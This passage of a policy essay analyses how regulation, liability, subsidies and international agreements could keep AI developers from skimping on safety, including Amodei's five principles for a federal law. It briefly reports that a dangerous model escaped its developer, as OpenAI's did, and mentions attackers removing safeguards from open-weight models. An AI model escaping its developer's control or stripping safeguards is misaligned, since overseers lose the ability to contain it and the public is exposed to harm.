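The suspension may still have prevented some harm. An attacker who had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have had to switch to a weaker open-weight model. That benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up, but hosted providers still lose as much from a suspension. Governments therefore have less time to use export controls this way after each new model is released, and repeated suspensions would lead customers to keep a foreign open-weight model ready.

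### Sharing the cost of safety

Developers can lower the alignment tax by doing some safety work together. Suppose a good set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs $20 million to build. Five companies that each build their own spend $100 million in total, but if they build one together, each pays $4 million. Skipping the tests would then save a company $4 million relative to its rivals, rather than $20 million.

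Felstead lists several ways companies could cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other and pooling computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, also has an arrangement for its members to share information.

Competition law makes some cooperation between companies risky. An agreement to pause development could look like an agreement to restrict output, and companies that exchange safety information might reveal commercially sensitive plans. Joint tests seem easier to defend, since they needn't limit what anyone sells. American regulators withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. Felstead proposes new guidance and legislation modeled on existing protections for joint research, so that companies would know in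 advance what is legal.

Legal protection makes it easier for companies to cooperate if they already want to. It gives other companies no reason to join, and it has no effect on people who remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

Governments could also subsidize computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing affects safety when developers compete. When the developers are alike, a higher price improves safety only if extra spending increases performance faster than it increases safety. In that case, cheaper computing for everyone could make AI more dangerous, because developers would use it mainly to compete on performance.

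A subsidy tied to safety avoids this problem. In the two-developer game, a developer gains 2 by skipping safety if its rival pays for it, and 1 if its rival also skips it. A subsidy worth more than 2, available only to developers that pay for safety, makes paying the better choice in both cases. Taxpayers would then bear much of the alignment tax. A penalty of the same size would have the same effect without costing taxpayers anything, since neither developer would choose to incur it. But a penalty needs a regulator with authority over the developer, while a subsidy can attract a developer that would otherwise stay outside the rules.

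SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support AI research and safety testing. A consortium must report on the cluster's design and funding by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The cluster could help academics and startups test models, but it would do little to change the incentives of a large developer with its own data centers.

### Liability and government purchasing

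Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. In theory, that private loss could make safety worthwhile in the two-developer game, but the company's expected payment can be far smaller than the expected harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, investigators have a 20% chance of tracing it to the developer, and the developer can pay at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer's expected payment is 1% × 20% × $10 billion, or $20 million.

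Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new regulation. He argues that AI companies that fail to take reasonable care should pay for the resulting harm in proportion to their fault, and that complying with an AI law shouldn't exempt them from this liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability alone can't ensure safety because the incentives are misaligned.

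Apportioning blame is especially difficult for open-weight models. A fraud might involve the original developer, someone who removed the model's safeguards, a company that hosted it and the criminal who used it. The criminal is the most to blame but often the hardest to find. If courts held developers responsible for foreseeable removal of safeguards, developers would have a reason to test for it, which they would mostly lack if courts blamed only the person who removed them.

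Through procurement rules, a government can refuse to buy AI from companies that skip outside testing. This gives developers that want government contracts a reason to pay for the tests even if no law requires them, but it won't work on developers that don't want those contracts.

The rules also have to address whether a model has safeguards. The House committee chairs who investigated Chinese open-weight models want to keep those models out of federal contract work. That might reduce dependence on foreign developers, but it would still allow an American open-weight model with no safeguards.

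### Amodei's five principles

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would go well beyond disclosure. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes its five principles.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models, and the government could block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
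- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to airplanes, which need to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. It would have required tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The November principles add powers over what companies do with models before releasing them. These powers matter because a dangerous model could do damage inside the company that built it, or escape, as OpenAI's did.

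This plan would do more than the state laws to stop competitors from gaining by spending less on safety. Amodei argues that self-regulation can't be a complete solution because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. If every rival has to wait 60 days, none can get ahead by skipping the wait. The tests would have to be demanding, though, since Tsoy's model suggests that a minimum below what companies already choose changes nothing.

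Mandatory tests could also limit open-weight releases by developers under American jurisdiction. For this to work, the law would have to treat offering weights for free download as a release, and testers would have to examine what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, since no known training method reliably resists determined tampering.

Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

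Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders support AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### Who gains from strict rules

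Large AI companies could benefit from the rules they ask for. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

Fixed compliance costs are a bigger burden for small companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Companies with lawyers and safety teams can absorb the expense, while a small open-weight developer might have to stop releasing models. Customers would then have fewer alternatives, and the remaining companies could pass more of the alignment tax on to them.

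Legislators can reduce this problem with thresholds. The state laws apply their full requirements only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the EU exempts many smaller open-weight models from paperwork. Amodei's principles would also burden Anthropic, because they would let the government block its releases and would require it to wait before using new models for research. A company trying only to hurt its competitors would probably ask for something narrower.

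However, even with thresholds, the objection still applies to the most capable open-weight models. A hosted provider can use filters and monitoring to comply with a rule that models stay safe after release, but an open-weight developer may have no way to comply. The rule would then favor hosted providers, even if that wasn't its purpose. It would be justified if a model with its safeguards removed could help someone cause an epidemic, even though Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from keeping that model off the internet. But if the model adds little to what criminals can already do, the rule mostly protects those companies from competition.

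Independent testing can help settle which case applies. Cohen told Stanton that governments need "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Regulators with their own experts could base rules on what a model can do after tampering, and wouldn't have to rely on hosted providers' claims about their rivals.

### Rules that stop at the border

A US law could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but Americans could still download one published by a company in a country without such a law. The EU claims authority over foreign developers that supply its market, but a developer with no European business has less to lose from a fine.

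Amodei would handle Chinese competition by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese developers from using data centers remotely, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation. These measures could delay the next Chinese model and give defenders more time. They can't affect a model that people have already downloaded, and they don't require Chinese developers to spend anything on safety.

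An agreement between the United States and China would cover the developers of nearly all the most capable models. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't require either country to test a model before its developer publishes the weights.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports an initiative, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, to create an international body that would monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Without American and Chinese participation, such a body could publish warnings about the leading models but would have no authority to inspect them before release.
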